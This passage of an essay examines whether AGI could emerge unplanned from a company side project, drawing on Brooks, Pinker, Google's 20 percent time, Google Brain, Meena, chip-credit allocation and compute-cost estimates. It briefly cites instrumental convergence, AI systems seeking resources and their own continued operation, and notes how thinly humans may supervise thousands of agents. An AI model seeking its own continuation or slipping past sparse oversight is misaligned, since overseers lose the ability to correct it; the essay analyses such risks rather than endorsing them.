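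One category in *TASRA* at first seems to support the case for an accident. Critch and Russell sort harms by asking a series of questions about the people who made the technology, and "Type 2: Bigger than expected" covers cases where one group is responsible and did not expect a major effect on society. In one of their invented stories, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months and then releases it for free. More than half of people in their twenties end up using it. When it advises whole groups of friends to distance themselves from sources of stress, many leave their jobs or colleges together. The company could not have seen this effect in its tests because it had never recruited groups of friends.

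The chatbot in the story is more popular than its makers expected, but no more intelligent. Type 2 concerns the size of an effect, and a quite limited program can have a huge effect. An accidental AGI in an advertising department would belong in Type 2, but so would a leaked database. Critch and Russell designed their scheme to cover every possible harm, so an event's place in it doesn't make the event likely. The story is more useful for what it implies about testing, because the makers tested their product for the wrong thing.

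Brooks and Pinker think the idea misrepresents how people make complicated machines. Brooks told Salon (2002) that engineers would build robots one after another over decades, decide which traits they liked, and put controls on any "uppity" ones. When the interviewer asked about a lone genius building a monster, he compared it to somebody building a 747 in the backyard. In his 2017 essay, he complained that people who worry about AI imagine today's world with one new invention dropped into it, as Hollywood does. He wrote that merely annoying machines will come first, then really grumpy ones, then machines somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent than an evil superintelligence, so people will have had plenty of practice before an evil superintelligence exists.

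Pinker makes much the same case from engineering in general, arguing that people develop AI in small steps, to meet several requirements at once, and test it before they use it. In Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he notes that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He finds it incredible that people smart enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without checking how it works. Fiction may have made the accident seem more plausible than it is. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* describes a Vernor Vinge novella in which a government agency abandons a security program but accidentally leaves some code behind, creating the first self-aware computer. The article calls this one of the most common dodges in robot stories, because it spares the writer from explaining how anyone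 built the machine.

The comparison with a 747 works for the hardware, since nobody assembles a data centre by accident or runs training for months without noticing the bill. It works less well for what the training produces. Engineers design every part of a 747 to do a particular job. In a large neural network, they choose the design, the data and the objective, but the training process sets billions of internal numbers that no engineer ever looks at. A company can therefore undertake a project deliberately and still be surprised by some of the resulting abilities. Brooks's remark about the backyard was also about a lone inventor, whereas a large technology company has the equivalent of an aircraft factory.

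Brooks's account of recent history also fits poorly with his confidence that people will see AGI coming. He wrote in 2017 that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had been thirty years in the making and that "no one was able to predict it, nor saw it coming". He allowed that other neglected areas of research might suddenly improve many AI applications at once. AGI could therefore still arrive unforeseen, even if grumpy machines came first. A commenter in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* similarly thought it made no sense to worry that Google's existing projects were dangerous, but would not rule out a breakthrough from an unexpected direction within 25 years.

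Pinker's view of intelligence is a stronger argument against an accident than his Cuisinart example. He describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with its own knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. On that view, improving a click predictor only makes it better at predicting clicks. He also wrote that AI systems had little ability to handle problems they weren't set up to solve. Language models have made that description out of date, because one training objective gave them skills in many domains. But those skills came from text about many domains, which is consistent with Pinker's claim that knowledge is central. This suggests that a side project deserves more suspicion if its model learns from nearly everything people write than if it learns from click logs.

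The ad team does test its system before use, but only for the click rate, which goes up. The designer of a food processor fits a guard because the blade is a known danger, while the ad team doesn't know of any danger to guard against. Pinker notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent over about a century, and credits the regulators and engineers who studied accident statistics. That record is impressive, but learning this way requires that accidents happen and that people survive to study them.

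Pinker also argues that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, so an accidental AGI might want nothing beyond more clicks. Commenters in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he was ignoring instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same things, such as money, computing power and their own continued operation. Whether Pinker is right matters a great deal for how dangerous an accident would be but has little bearing on its likelihood.

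The remaining objection is that AGI will come gradually. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has said publicly that human-level AI will not be a single event in which somebody discovers the secret and switches on a machine. If he and Brooks are right, the world won't go from ad programs to AGI over one holiday weekend. But steady progress across a whole field can still look sudden to one team. Engineers who replace a ten-year-old click predictor with the latest method get ten years of progress at once. Gradual change is also easy to miss, and Norvig suspected that people would recognise AGI only in hindsight.

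An agreed milestone on the way to AGI would help. Brooks's 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* implies one. He argued that an AGI should be able to drive at least as well as a person, so AGI could not arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere, which he thought were decades away. This is sound if AGI must do everything a person can. But AGI usually means a machine that matches people at *most* cognitive tasks, and a program could do most office work without being able to drive. AGI in this looser sense could therefore arrive before self-driving cars, and anyone waiting for the cars as a sign would miss it.

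So by-products are possible, and language models have made them more plausible. But those models became broadly capable because they were trained on very broad data and companies kept paying for more of it. An advertising team does not have that data or funding by default. The arguments of Brooks and Pinker make unintended AGI look improbable, mainly because ordinary projects have ordinary goals and stop when they reach them. Those arguments are much weaker against unforeseen AGI, whose builders want generality.

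### Why it might be a large company

In 2013 a LessWrong user argued that a large organisation, most likely Google, would probably build the first human-level AI. The user's main reason was that past achievements such as the flight to the moon and the sequencing of the human genome had come from very large investments. A brilliant individual could in principle have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but none did. Google had the computers, the people, the data and the scanned books. The user reckoned that somebody who started with a billion dollars would still be 15 years and $299 billion behind.

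The post opened with a joke prediction that the AI would start up between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, when Google's servers were least busy. A reader who wrote software at Google objected that the servers probably did plenty of work when traffic was light, such as combining logs and mining data, and that an AI team would have its own large allocation of machines and use it around the clock. This was one engineer's reasoning, not an official account, but it is relevant to the ad team, whose manager lets them use idle machines. If a company already fills its quiet hours with other jobs, a side project has to compete for computing time, and somebody has to approve it.

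Other readers doubted that money mattered most. One thought the algorithm was the hard part, and that Google's computers would matter only once somebody had it, when they would let an AI take off in a day instead of perhaps a month. The same reader thought Google's data was hardly an advantage, since the internet offers practically unlimited data to anyone. The objection about algorithms looks weaker now, because the leading AI companies have found that they need very expensive training runs as well as good methods. Another reader expected Google to end up with an automatic plagiarist of ideas, a program with superhuman access to human knowledge but less than human skill at solving new problems. Some critics now say something similar about language models.

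The post's author believed that Google was more likely than any other single organisation to create AGI by accident. One reader pointed out that this could be true even if Google's chances were poor. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, a person who holds ten when everyone else holds one is the most likely winner, but has only a 1 percent chance. The author declined to give a figure for Google's chances when asked, and said elsewhere that much of the post wasn't meant literally.

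The historical examples do not support an accident, because the people who paid for the moon landing and the genome project intended those results. If AGI is like these projects, it will come from a big budget and a stated goal. That is a reason to expect a large company to build it, but also to expect the company to be trying. At best, the argument supports unforeseen AGI, since even a well-funded project can finish ahead of schedule.

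The author also concluded that an accident at a large company would be easier to catch than one in a basement. A human-level AI that ran on a desktop computer could become far more intelligent by spreading to more machines. One that already needed most of Google's data centres would have few more machines to take. It would have to redesign itself to run on less, which is harder and would give somebody at the company time to notice. The Google engineer disagreed, arguing that an AI with those data centres might find the more efficient design sooner than any human team, so starting with that much hardware could make things worse. Neither of them had evidence about how hard such a redesign would be.

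A large company does have one feature that the comparison with the moon landing leaves out, which is the number of separate things it is doing. If a company has $N$ side projects and each has a small, independent probability $p$ of producing AGI, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx Np \quad \text{when } Np \text{ is small.}$$

If each project had a one-in-a-million chance of producing AGI by accident, an invented figure, a company with 1,000 projects would have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and a company with ten would have about 1 in 100,000. So a large company is more likely to produce AGI by accident, because more people there are trying more things. But the projects aren't really independent, since they use the same published methods and the same hardware. If the method for AGI is still beyond one ordinary team, it is probably beyond the other 999 too.

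## The record of 20 percent time

In Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told prospective investors that they encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time, on top of their regular projects, on whatever they thought would most benefit Google. Long before Google was founded, the manufacturer 3M let its technical staff spend 15 percent of their time on their own ideas, and the Post-it note is the best-known result.

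Page and Brin cited two products that employees had prototyped in 20 percent time, Google News and AdSense for content, which puts ads on other people's websites. The founders expected most risky projects to fail, and they planned to put "the vast majority" of Google's resources into search and advertising. So an employee could start a project without much backing, but the company had to decide to expand it. The accident scenario requires a project that gets big without that decision, or one whose backers misunderstand what they are funding.

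Some side projects became very important. By 2013 AdSense brought in about a quarter of Google's annual revenue of more than $50 billion, according to Quartz's *Google’s “20% time,” which brought you Gmail and AdSense*. Later accounts may have added to the list of successes, though. Quartz and other outlets credit 20 percent time with Gmail, but Page and Brin discussed Gmail in their letter without naming it as an example.

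In STVP's *License to Pursue Dreams* (2024), a transcript of a talk, a speaker from Google claims that half of what the company launched in the second half of 2005 came out of 20 percent time. The speaker divides 50 percent by 20 percent and concludes that people produced two and a half times as much as one would expect. That calculation is valid only if every launch took equal effort and employees spent exactly a fifth of their hours on these projects. The claim is decent evidence that many Google products began in 20 percent time, but it doesn't measure how productive that time was.

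In *How Google Works*, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his colleague Jonathan Rosenberg say that people misunderstood 20 percent time, which was more about freedom than time. They say it was closer to 120 percent, because employees often did the extra work on nights and weekends. Employees could also save the time up, and one of Rosenberg's product managers took a whole summer for a side project. As long as the regular job didn't suffer, nobody could stop an employee from spending time on a side project.

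These terms were generous for engineers like the four in the ad department. A summer is long enough to build and test a learning program, and they would not have needed to convince a manager that it was a good idea.

### Whether the policy survived

In August 2013 Quartz reported that the policy was "as good as dead". Its main source, an anonymous former employee, said that Google first made engineers get a manager's approval for 20 percent projects, which had previously been every employee's right, and that senior management then strongly discouraged managers from approving any. Google measured each team's productivity on the assumption that people spent all their time on their main jobs, so a manager who approved one would look worse.

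Quartz connected this to Page's decision to put more people behind fewer projects after he became chief executive in 2011. He closed Google Labs, where the company had shown its experiments to the public. New ideas increasingly came from Google X, a separate laboratory for ambitious projects such as self-driving cars.

Current employees objected. Quartz's *Google engineers insist 20% time is not dead* quotes an anonymous engineer from an online discussion who had used the time for over seven years. The engineer said that engineers needed no permission and that between 20 and 40 percent of their own projects had produced real results, but agreed that the policy was effectively dead because Google's performance reviews seldom rewarded such work. The engineer said people really needed 40 percent time, half to do the project and half to tell everyone about it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's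 Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013) reported that Matt Cutts, a manager posting under his own name, defended the policy in the same discussion, and that Google officially stated it was still part of the culture.

Most of these people were anonymous, and Cutts was defending his employer, but their accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Engineers could usually start a side project, but they did much of the work in their own time and risked lower performance ratings. Quartz concluded that only a minority of engineers started one, but gave no figure. A company with tens of thousands of engineers may therefore have far fewer serious side projects than its official policy suggests, which lowers the chance that one of them succeeds by accident.

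Another engineer in the discussion thought the main benefit was access to Google's computing infrastructure. An employee experimenting at home on a weekend would have had one computer, but at Google could use tools and machines that the company had built for its own products.

20 percent time continued for some years after reports that it had ended, since one of the AI projects described below began as a 20 percent project around 2018. It is unclear how much of the practice remains in 2026. Brin's 2025 memo pressed the Gemini staff to work harder, and people under such pressure probably have little energy for their own projects.

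### Early language programs

The imaginary ad team has a real counterpart. Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000, hoping to earn enough money to work on AI for as long as he liked. Elad Gil, who interviewed him for No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), recalled that when Gil joined Google, one of its main systems for choosing ads was a program called Phil. Gil believed Shazeer had written it with a colleague. Shazeer said people might not call his early projects AI now, though they had seemed pretty smart at the time.

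Someone who badly wanted to build AI worked on ads at a company with a lot of computers, and produced a system for choosing ads. It's only one case, and the methods of the time were weak, but it fits the expectation that an ad project produces an ad program even when the person writing it has larger ambitions.

Jeff Dean, one of Google's first few dozen employees, told a similar story about translation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. In about 2007 Google's translation team won a government contest with a program that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. Dean wasn't on the team, but he contacted its leader and spent two or three months helping make the program fast enough to release. The program relied on counts of how often each sequence of five words occurred in 2 trillion words of text from the web. Dean compressed the counts until they fitted in the memory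 of 200 machines, which cut the time per sentence to about a tenth of a second.

Other Google teams then used the same kind of system for tasks such as suggesting the rest of a phrase as someone typed. Dean did not describe this as a 20 percent project, but it had several features of the accident scenario. An engineer joined out of interest, and the project had an ordinary commercial purpose, used a lot of hardware, and involved predicting words, a task that later became central to AI.

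Patel asked whether they had suspected at the time that a more sophisticated version would amount to intelligence. Shazeer answered, "Not really." He was right about that program, which was only a very large lookup table. Google's engineers had found a very promising task years before they had a method that could do much with it. Somebody could have found the method first, and these engineers were not expecting it.

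### Google Brain

Dean's part in Google Brain, the research group that made neural networks central to Google's products, began in 20 percent time, and people often say the whole project did. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Google Brain*, Dean ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, in a Google kitchen in early 2011. Ng told him about Project Marvin, an existing Google effort to experiment with neural networks. Dean started working on it in his 20 percent time and soon brought in another researcher, Greg Corrado. Ng invited Quoc Le, one of his graduate students.

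The notes to The Moonshot Podcast's *Andrew Ng on Deep Learning and Google Brain* indicate that Ng had already taken his ideas to Google X. The project was therefore based in a laboratory that Google had set up for long shots, and at least the managers there did not discover it after the fact. "Side project" describes how Dean divided his working hours.

Its aim was also broad. According to *Brain*, X's own account, the team hoped to train a network whose learning would be "so accurate and so general" that it would open up new uses for machine learning. They also wanted to move neural networks from the laboratory into everyday products faster. Dean remembered a more technical goal of building the infrastructure to train very large networks.

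At the time, Google's data centres had only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips that later became standard for this work. The team connected 2,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores and trained a network on 10 million unlabelled still frames from YouTube. The network had to reduce each frame to a more abstract description and then reconstruct the frame from it.

After some training, one unit in the network's top layer responded strongly to cats' faces seen from the front and to little else. A network that has to reconstruct millions of YouTube frames benefits from having some compact way to represent a cat. Other units responded to human faces or to the backs of pedestrians. The team then tested the network on a standard set of labelled images with 20,000 categories, where it improved on the previous best result by 60 percent in relative terms. (If the earlier program had been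 right 10 percent of the time, for example, a 60 percent relative improvement would make it right 16 percent of the time.)

X's account differs in one detail: it describes the input as images of cats taken from the videos, while Dean said the frames were random. Dean's version makes more sense, because a cat detector would be much less surprising in a network that had seen only cats.

The network's makers had not asked for a cat detector, but they were hoping for something of the kind, so the ability was not entirely unforeseen. They found it because they examined what individual units responded to. The imaginary ad team looks only at the click rate. If its model had developed a unit that responded to, say, people about to change jobs, the team would have profited from it without learning that it existed.

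Dean was also an unusual part-time volunteer. Shazeer remembered him as knowing everything about Google's early systems because he had "basically written everything". An ordinary engineer with the same idea might not have got the 2,000 computers that the project had by 2012. The project moved from X into Google's main organisation late that year. X says the team itself decided that it was ready, and does not mention a safety review. There was little reason for one, given what the network could do.

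Google Brain is good evidence that a few people with spare hours can start a project that changes a company's direction within two years. It is weak evidence for unintended AGI, because the people involved wanted general learning and had the company's support. If a similar project had gone much further than the people behind it expected, the result would have been unforeseen rather than unintended AGI.

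### Meena

The chatbot Meena is closer to the scenario because it started with less support. Daniel De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since his childhood in Brazil. According to Shazeer, who later founded a company with him, De Freitas joined Google Brain because he thought neural language models could produce a chatbot that talked about anything. Earlier chatbots had mostly relied on hand-written rules. De Freitas began working on Meena around 2018, according to a Business Insider article that draws on the Wall Street Journal's interviews with former colleagues.

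De Freitas "did not get a lot of headcount", Shazeer told the No Priors podcast, so he ran Meena as a 20 percent project and recruited what Shazeer called an army of helpers, who neglected their day jobs to work on it. He also asked colleagues for their quotas of time on Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). Shazeer noticed the project when he looked at a list of who was using the chips and wondered why something he had never heard of had 30 credits.

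It is unclear exactly when managers learned of Meena. The remark about headcount suggests that someone responsible for staffing knew of it early and gave it a low priority. De Freitas also could not have kept the project secret, because he got his staff and computing power by telling people about it.

Shazeer joined and helped move Meena onto much larger language models, and the chatbot then spread quickly among Google's staff. When Google announced Meena publicly, it claimed that Meena was better than any other chatbot. Google had trained it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social media, 8.5 times as much data as OpenAI had used for its model GPT-2, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*. Meena could make up jokes, though bad ones. Google later renamed the system LaMDA.

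Business Insider reported that De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to release the chatbot to the public, but Google's executives refused because of safety concerns. Shazeer put it more mildly, guessing that large companies worry about any product that "can say anything" and weigh the possible losses against the possible gains. He thought a start-up could move faster, and the two men left and founded Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities.

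This review blocked Meena's public release, which is evidence against the idea that a large company will put any impressive program straight into service. But by then the team had trained the model, enlarged it and let colleagues all over the company talk to it. An AGI with access to the company's code or machines could do harm at any of those stages. Executives were also considering what a chatbot might say to customers, which is a different problem from what a very capable program might do. The refusal didn't end the work either, since the people who knew how to build the system took their knowledge elsewhere.

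After they had left, a Google engineer became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and his claim made the news. The episode is relevant to whether anyone would recognise an AGI in time. One employee can raise an alarm that nearly everyone else considers a mistake, so a company needs a way to check such claims that doesn't depend on how many people believe them.

Meena partly meets the third condition for an accident, that a project with another purpose runs the method at scale. A volunteer effort obtained serious computing power. Its purpose was open-ended conversation, but Shazeer saw much more potential in it. He told No Priors that predicting the next word was "AI complete", the term Page had used for search, and that a system good enough at it could be asked how to cure cancer. He had been working on the problem since about 2015, before he and his colleagues designed the transformer.

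That also makes the transformer a weaker example of a method discovered without research aimed at AGI. Google tested it mainly on translation, but at least one of its inventors was already looking for a way to achieve very general ability.

### Paying for chips with credits

Shazeer began working on the transformer after he overheard colleagues discussing it in the next cubicle and offered to help. He had returned to Google in 2012 after happening to sit near Dean's team at lunch. An organisation where people can join whatever interests them is good at spreading ideas in this way, but it can be much worse at concentrating hardware on one of them.

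David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI while it developed its early GPT models, then spent a year leading Google's work on large language models. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalled waking up worried every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Google would build such a model first. Google had more computing power and the people who had invented the underlying methods, and Shazeer had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017.

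When he arrived at Google, he learned why it hadn't. Google Brain shared out its chips through an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace. Each researcher received a credit, and supply and demand determined how many chips it bought. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs.

Luan did not give the exact rule. If the market simply divided the chips in proportion to the credits in use, a project's share would be

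$$\text{chips for the project} = \text{all chips} \times \frac{\text{credits the project spends}}{\text{credits everyone spends}}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 chips and researchers are spending 500 credits. One credit buys 20 chips, which is enough to try out an idea. Thirty credits, the number Shazeer saw beside Meena's name, buy 600 chips, or 6 percent of the total. To get half of the chips, a project would need 250 credits, so its leader would have to win over half the group. (The 10,000 and 500 are invented.)

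A team also gets more chips for its credits when other people are away. If everyone else spends only 20 credits over a holiday, a team that spends 30 gets 60 percent of the hardware, or 6,000 chips. That makes the holiday in the ad team's story a sensible choice. But Patel said a big training run takes three to five months, and the other researchers would be back and wanting their chips before it finished.

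Luan's account should be read with some caution because it favors OpenAI, where he had worked, and the strategy of making a few big bets, which he had promoted there. His description of the market is still credible, because he worked inside it and Shazeer independently described people who had chip credits and could give them away. If the credits were the same kind, Meena's 30 exceeded the roughly 20 that Luan said a giant job required, so persuasion could sometimes secure enough credits.

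A credit market therefore makes an accident at very large scale less likely and secrecy harder. Each colleague who gives up a credit knows something about the project and has a reason to ask how it is going. They might still misjudge what the model can do, but dozens of curious AI researchers are more likely to test it than four engineers who see only a click rate.

Other departments may have had different rules, and a manager with an ads budget could presumably approve a large job without asking any researchers. Employees of a big company also don't automatically hear about projects elsewhere in it. Dean told Patel that Google eventually grew so large that he might get an email saying "Project Platypus", his invented example, was launching on Friday and have no idea what it was. Shazeer added that this was usually a very good surprise.

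Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs. By 2025 Shazeer and Dean were two of the three leaders of Gemini. The change probably reduces the chance of unintended AGI, because a chatbot enthusiast or an ad team can't use chips that go to Gemini. But it also puts more hardware behind a project that is trying to build AGI, which makes unforeseen AGI more of a concern.

### AI agents as extra staff

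De Freitas needed many helpers because he couldn't write and test everything himself. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, can now do some of that work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform, under human supervision.

If that many agents ran day and night, they would work about 5 million hours a week. An engineer with 20 percent time has eight hours a week for side projects. Even if it took 100 agent-hours to match one hour of an engineer's work, the agents would supply as much labour as 6,300 engineers do in their 20 percent time. But agents add to exploratory research only when somebody assigns them to explore, and many of Anthropic's may be doing routine work.

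Exploration is a good use for them, because most research ideas fail. Shazeer told Patel in 2025 that an idea which seems certain to work has about a 2 percent chance, if the researcher is brilliant. With 100 such ideas, each succeeding or failing independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

A small team could rarely test 100 ideas by hand, but it could have agents write and run the experiments. The true figure would be lower than 87 percent because agents that use the same model tend to propose similar ideas.

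Splitting the hardware matters less for this kind of search. Shazeer estimated that a leading laboratory had perhaps a million times as much computing power as it took to train the original transformer. If that were divided equally among 30,000 agents, each could train the original transformer about 33 times. The estimate is very loose, but it suggests that someone could discover an important method on a small share of a laboratory's machines, without collecting credits from colleagues.

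Agents help much less with experiments at the largest scale, which Shazeer called the one thing that automated research would not speed up. A laboratory can run only one or a few of these, and then people have to work out together why the result is good or bad. Dean suggested testing ideas at a thousandth of full size and enlarging only the promising ones. Those small tests would miss an ability that appears only in the full-sized model.

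So agents loosen the limit that staff time once set, mainly in the early stages of a project. They also remove one of the ways colleagues used to find out about a project, because someone who starts 50 agents doesn't have to recruit people and explain the project to each of them, as De Freitas had to with Meena.

Human supervision may also be thin. If 1,000 people each spent a 40-hour week watching 30,000 agents that never stopped, they could give each hour of an agent's work about 29 seconds of attention. Other programs can check the work and flag what looks odd, but somebody first has to decide what counts as odd. Supervisors at Anthropic, which is trying to build AGI, know that unexpected general ability is possible. But an ad team might have asked its few hundred agents only for a better click predictor, and the first person to question the project could be whoever approves its request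 for more chips.

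## How much computing power an unplanned project could use

The critics' strongest practical argument also rests on that request for chips. Nobody can train a frontier model on spare machines, so someone with a large budget has to approve the run, whatever the engineers say it is for.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that it used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly one twenty-fifth as much, according to Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models*.

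Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 required 246 million hours of computing on H100s, the Nvidia chips that xAI used, at a cost of about $490 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need more than three months to do that much computing, even if it ran nothing else. The estimate is rough because it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague.

No public estimate exists of the training compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest training run would now be around $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. This may be too high, since Epoch AI's Anson Ho observed that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

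The hardware for larger runs exists. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which cost about $35 billion, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could repeat Grok 4's run in roughly 15 days. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it as the largest, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), analysts expected the biggest cloud companies to make nearly $700 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute this year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

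A run like Grok 4's would use about 1 percent of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. Four engineers could not spend that much unnoticed, so the critics are right about secrecy. Somebody senior would have to know about the project and would probably ask what the money was buying. But that executive could approve $490 million for a better click predictor without anyone thinking about AGI.

### What a side project can get

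Google's cat-detecting network of 2012, which Jeff Dean worked on in his 20 percent time, gives a rough idea of what a favoured side project could once obtain. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, reported 16,000 processor cores running for three days. They gave no FLOP figure. If each core managed 10 billion useful operations per second, which is generous for an ordinary processor of the time, the total was

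$$16{,}000 \times 10^{10}\ \tfrac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{s}} \times 259{,}200\ \text{s} \approx 4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Training Grok 4 took about 12 million times as much computation as the 2012 experiment. If the experiment's cores ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the ratio would be 120 million. At the speed that Epoch's figures imply for Grok 4's training, a single H100 could run the 2012 experiment in about 20 hours, at a rental cost of around $40.

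By the standards of 2012, however, Google's network was one of the largest. It had a billion adjustable numbers, more than ten times as many as other large networks that Le and colleagues knew of. A project that began in somebody's spare hours could therefore match the leading projects, at least in size. Three years later, in *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) described a network 15 times as large, which they trained in eight days on 98 machines at a US national laboratory. Its design was simpler and they presented only early results, but it shows how quickly others could exceed a record in size. Since then, training the largest networks has come to require a very large budget.

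In the invented example of Google Brain's credit market, 30 credits bought 600 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, a team would have to run them day and night for 47 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A rival that started decades later with better chips would finish first.

A run 100 times smaller than Grok 4's would need only about 2.5 million chip-hours. It would cost about $5 million, which is a lot for a hobby but an ordinary expense for an advertising department that earns billions. The same 600 chips could do it in just under six months, and the 6,000 chips that the team could get while everyone else was on holiday could do it in 17 days.

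A training run on the scale of GPT-4's also now needs only a small share of the computing power that the richest companies own. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's largest site could do 23 such runs a month, so each would take about 4 percent of its monthly capacity. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI thinks the figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. One percent of the 1.6 million could complete a run like GPT-4's in about four weeks.

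AI laboratories already use much of their computing power for work that outsiders never hear about. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for 23 and 12 percent of this spending, respectively.

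Developing a new method costs far more than the final training run, so the ad team's $5 million would have to cover many failed attempts unless the team copied a method that already worked. But at a company that spends billions on experiments, a senior executive is unlikely to examine each one that costs a few million, so a middle manager could approve an unplanned project of that size.

Some of the hardware also belongs to people who aren't trying to build AGI. Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't used by the five richest frontier laboratories. Google and Meta, for instance, divide their chips among their AI laboratories, outside customers and other uses of AI. Whether a side project's hardware would suffice depends on the method, so nobody can judge that from the frontier figure alone.

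### The threshold falls

The usual reply to the critics is that training costs will fall. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a run that only a giant company can afford now may later fit within a department's budget.

Suppose a frontier model takes $C_1$ FLOP to train today, and that better methods divide the compute needed for the same performance by $g$ every year. After $t$ years, a model that good needs $C_1/g^t$. A side project with a budget of $C_2$ can afford it when the requirement has fallen to its own level:

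$$\frac{C_1}{g^t} = C_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g^t = \frac{C_1}{C_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_2)}{\ln g}$$

The wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a project with a hundredth of the frontier budget has to wait only twice as long as one with a tenth. A gap of 100 is a natural one to use because OpenAI has historically trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before, though Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 broke the pattern.

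The answer depends heavily on $g$, and published estimates of $g$ vary by a factor of 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest estimate in common use. The study compared about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news articles. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year.

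In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a sixfold gain from better methods. Individual tests become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into one scale of ability. They then compared models within families that Meta had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, to measure how much ability comes from compute alone, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods.

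The fastest estimates are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI's dangers. For each of a series of ability levels, MIRI tracked the least compute that anyone had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median rate at which this minimum fell was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across the levels was about 60-fold.

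| Gain per year ($g$) | Source | Wait for a project with 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

On any of these figures, a team with $5 million to spend could match Grok 4 within about four years of its release, provided it knew the best methods. Improving chips would shorten the wait further, because the same money buys more computing each year.

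### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure somewhat different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The MIRI analysis includes later stages, such as practice on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Companies greatly improved these later stages after 2023, which the older data do not cover. But models trained this way often do more computing each time they answer a question, so a reduction in training computation can partly reflect a shift of computing from training to use.

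Another difference is that Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, while the MIRI analysis looked at how fast others catch up with a model's inventor by any means. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on an existing model's answers in order to match it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier language model for 3 percent of the training compute.

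The faster rates are too high to use in judging whether a side project could produce the *first* AGI, because a team can only distil a model that already exists.

All the estimates are also statistically weak. The sixfold figure depends on which family of Meta's models is used: one gives 4, another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. MIRI's trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI points out that this method can produce absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. The MIRI post forecast about 20-fold progress for the coming year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Ho, who worked on both of the slower estimates, now guesses about tenfold a year once all training is included, with a range of 2 to 50. For a project with a hundredth of the frontier budget, Ho's figures imply a wait of two years, with a range of 1.2 to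 6.6.

Falling prices for using AI are a poor guide to $g$, although they are easier to find. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that those numbers also reflect better hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run.

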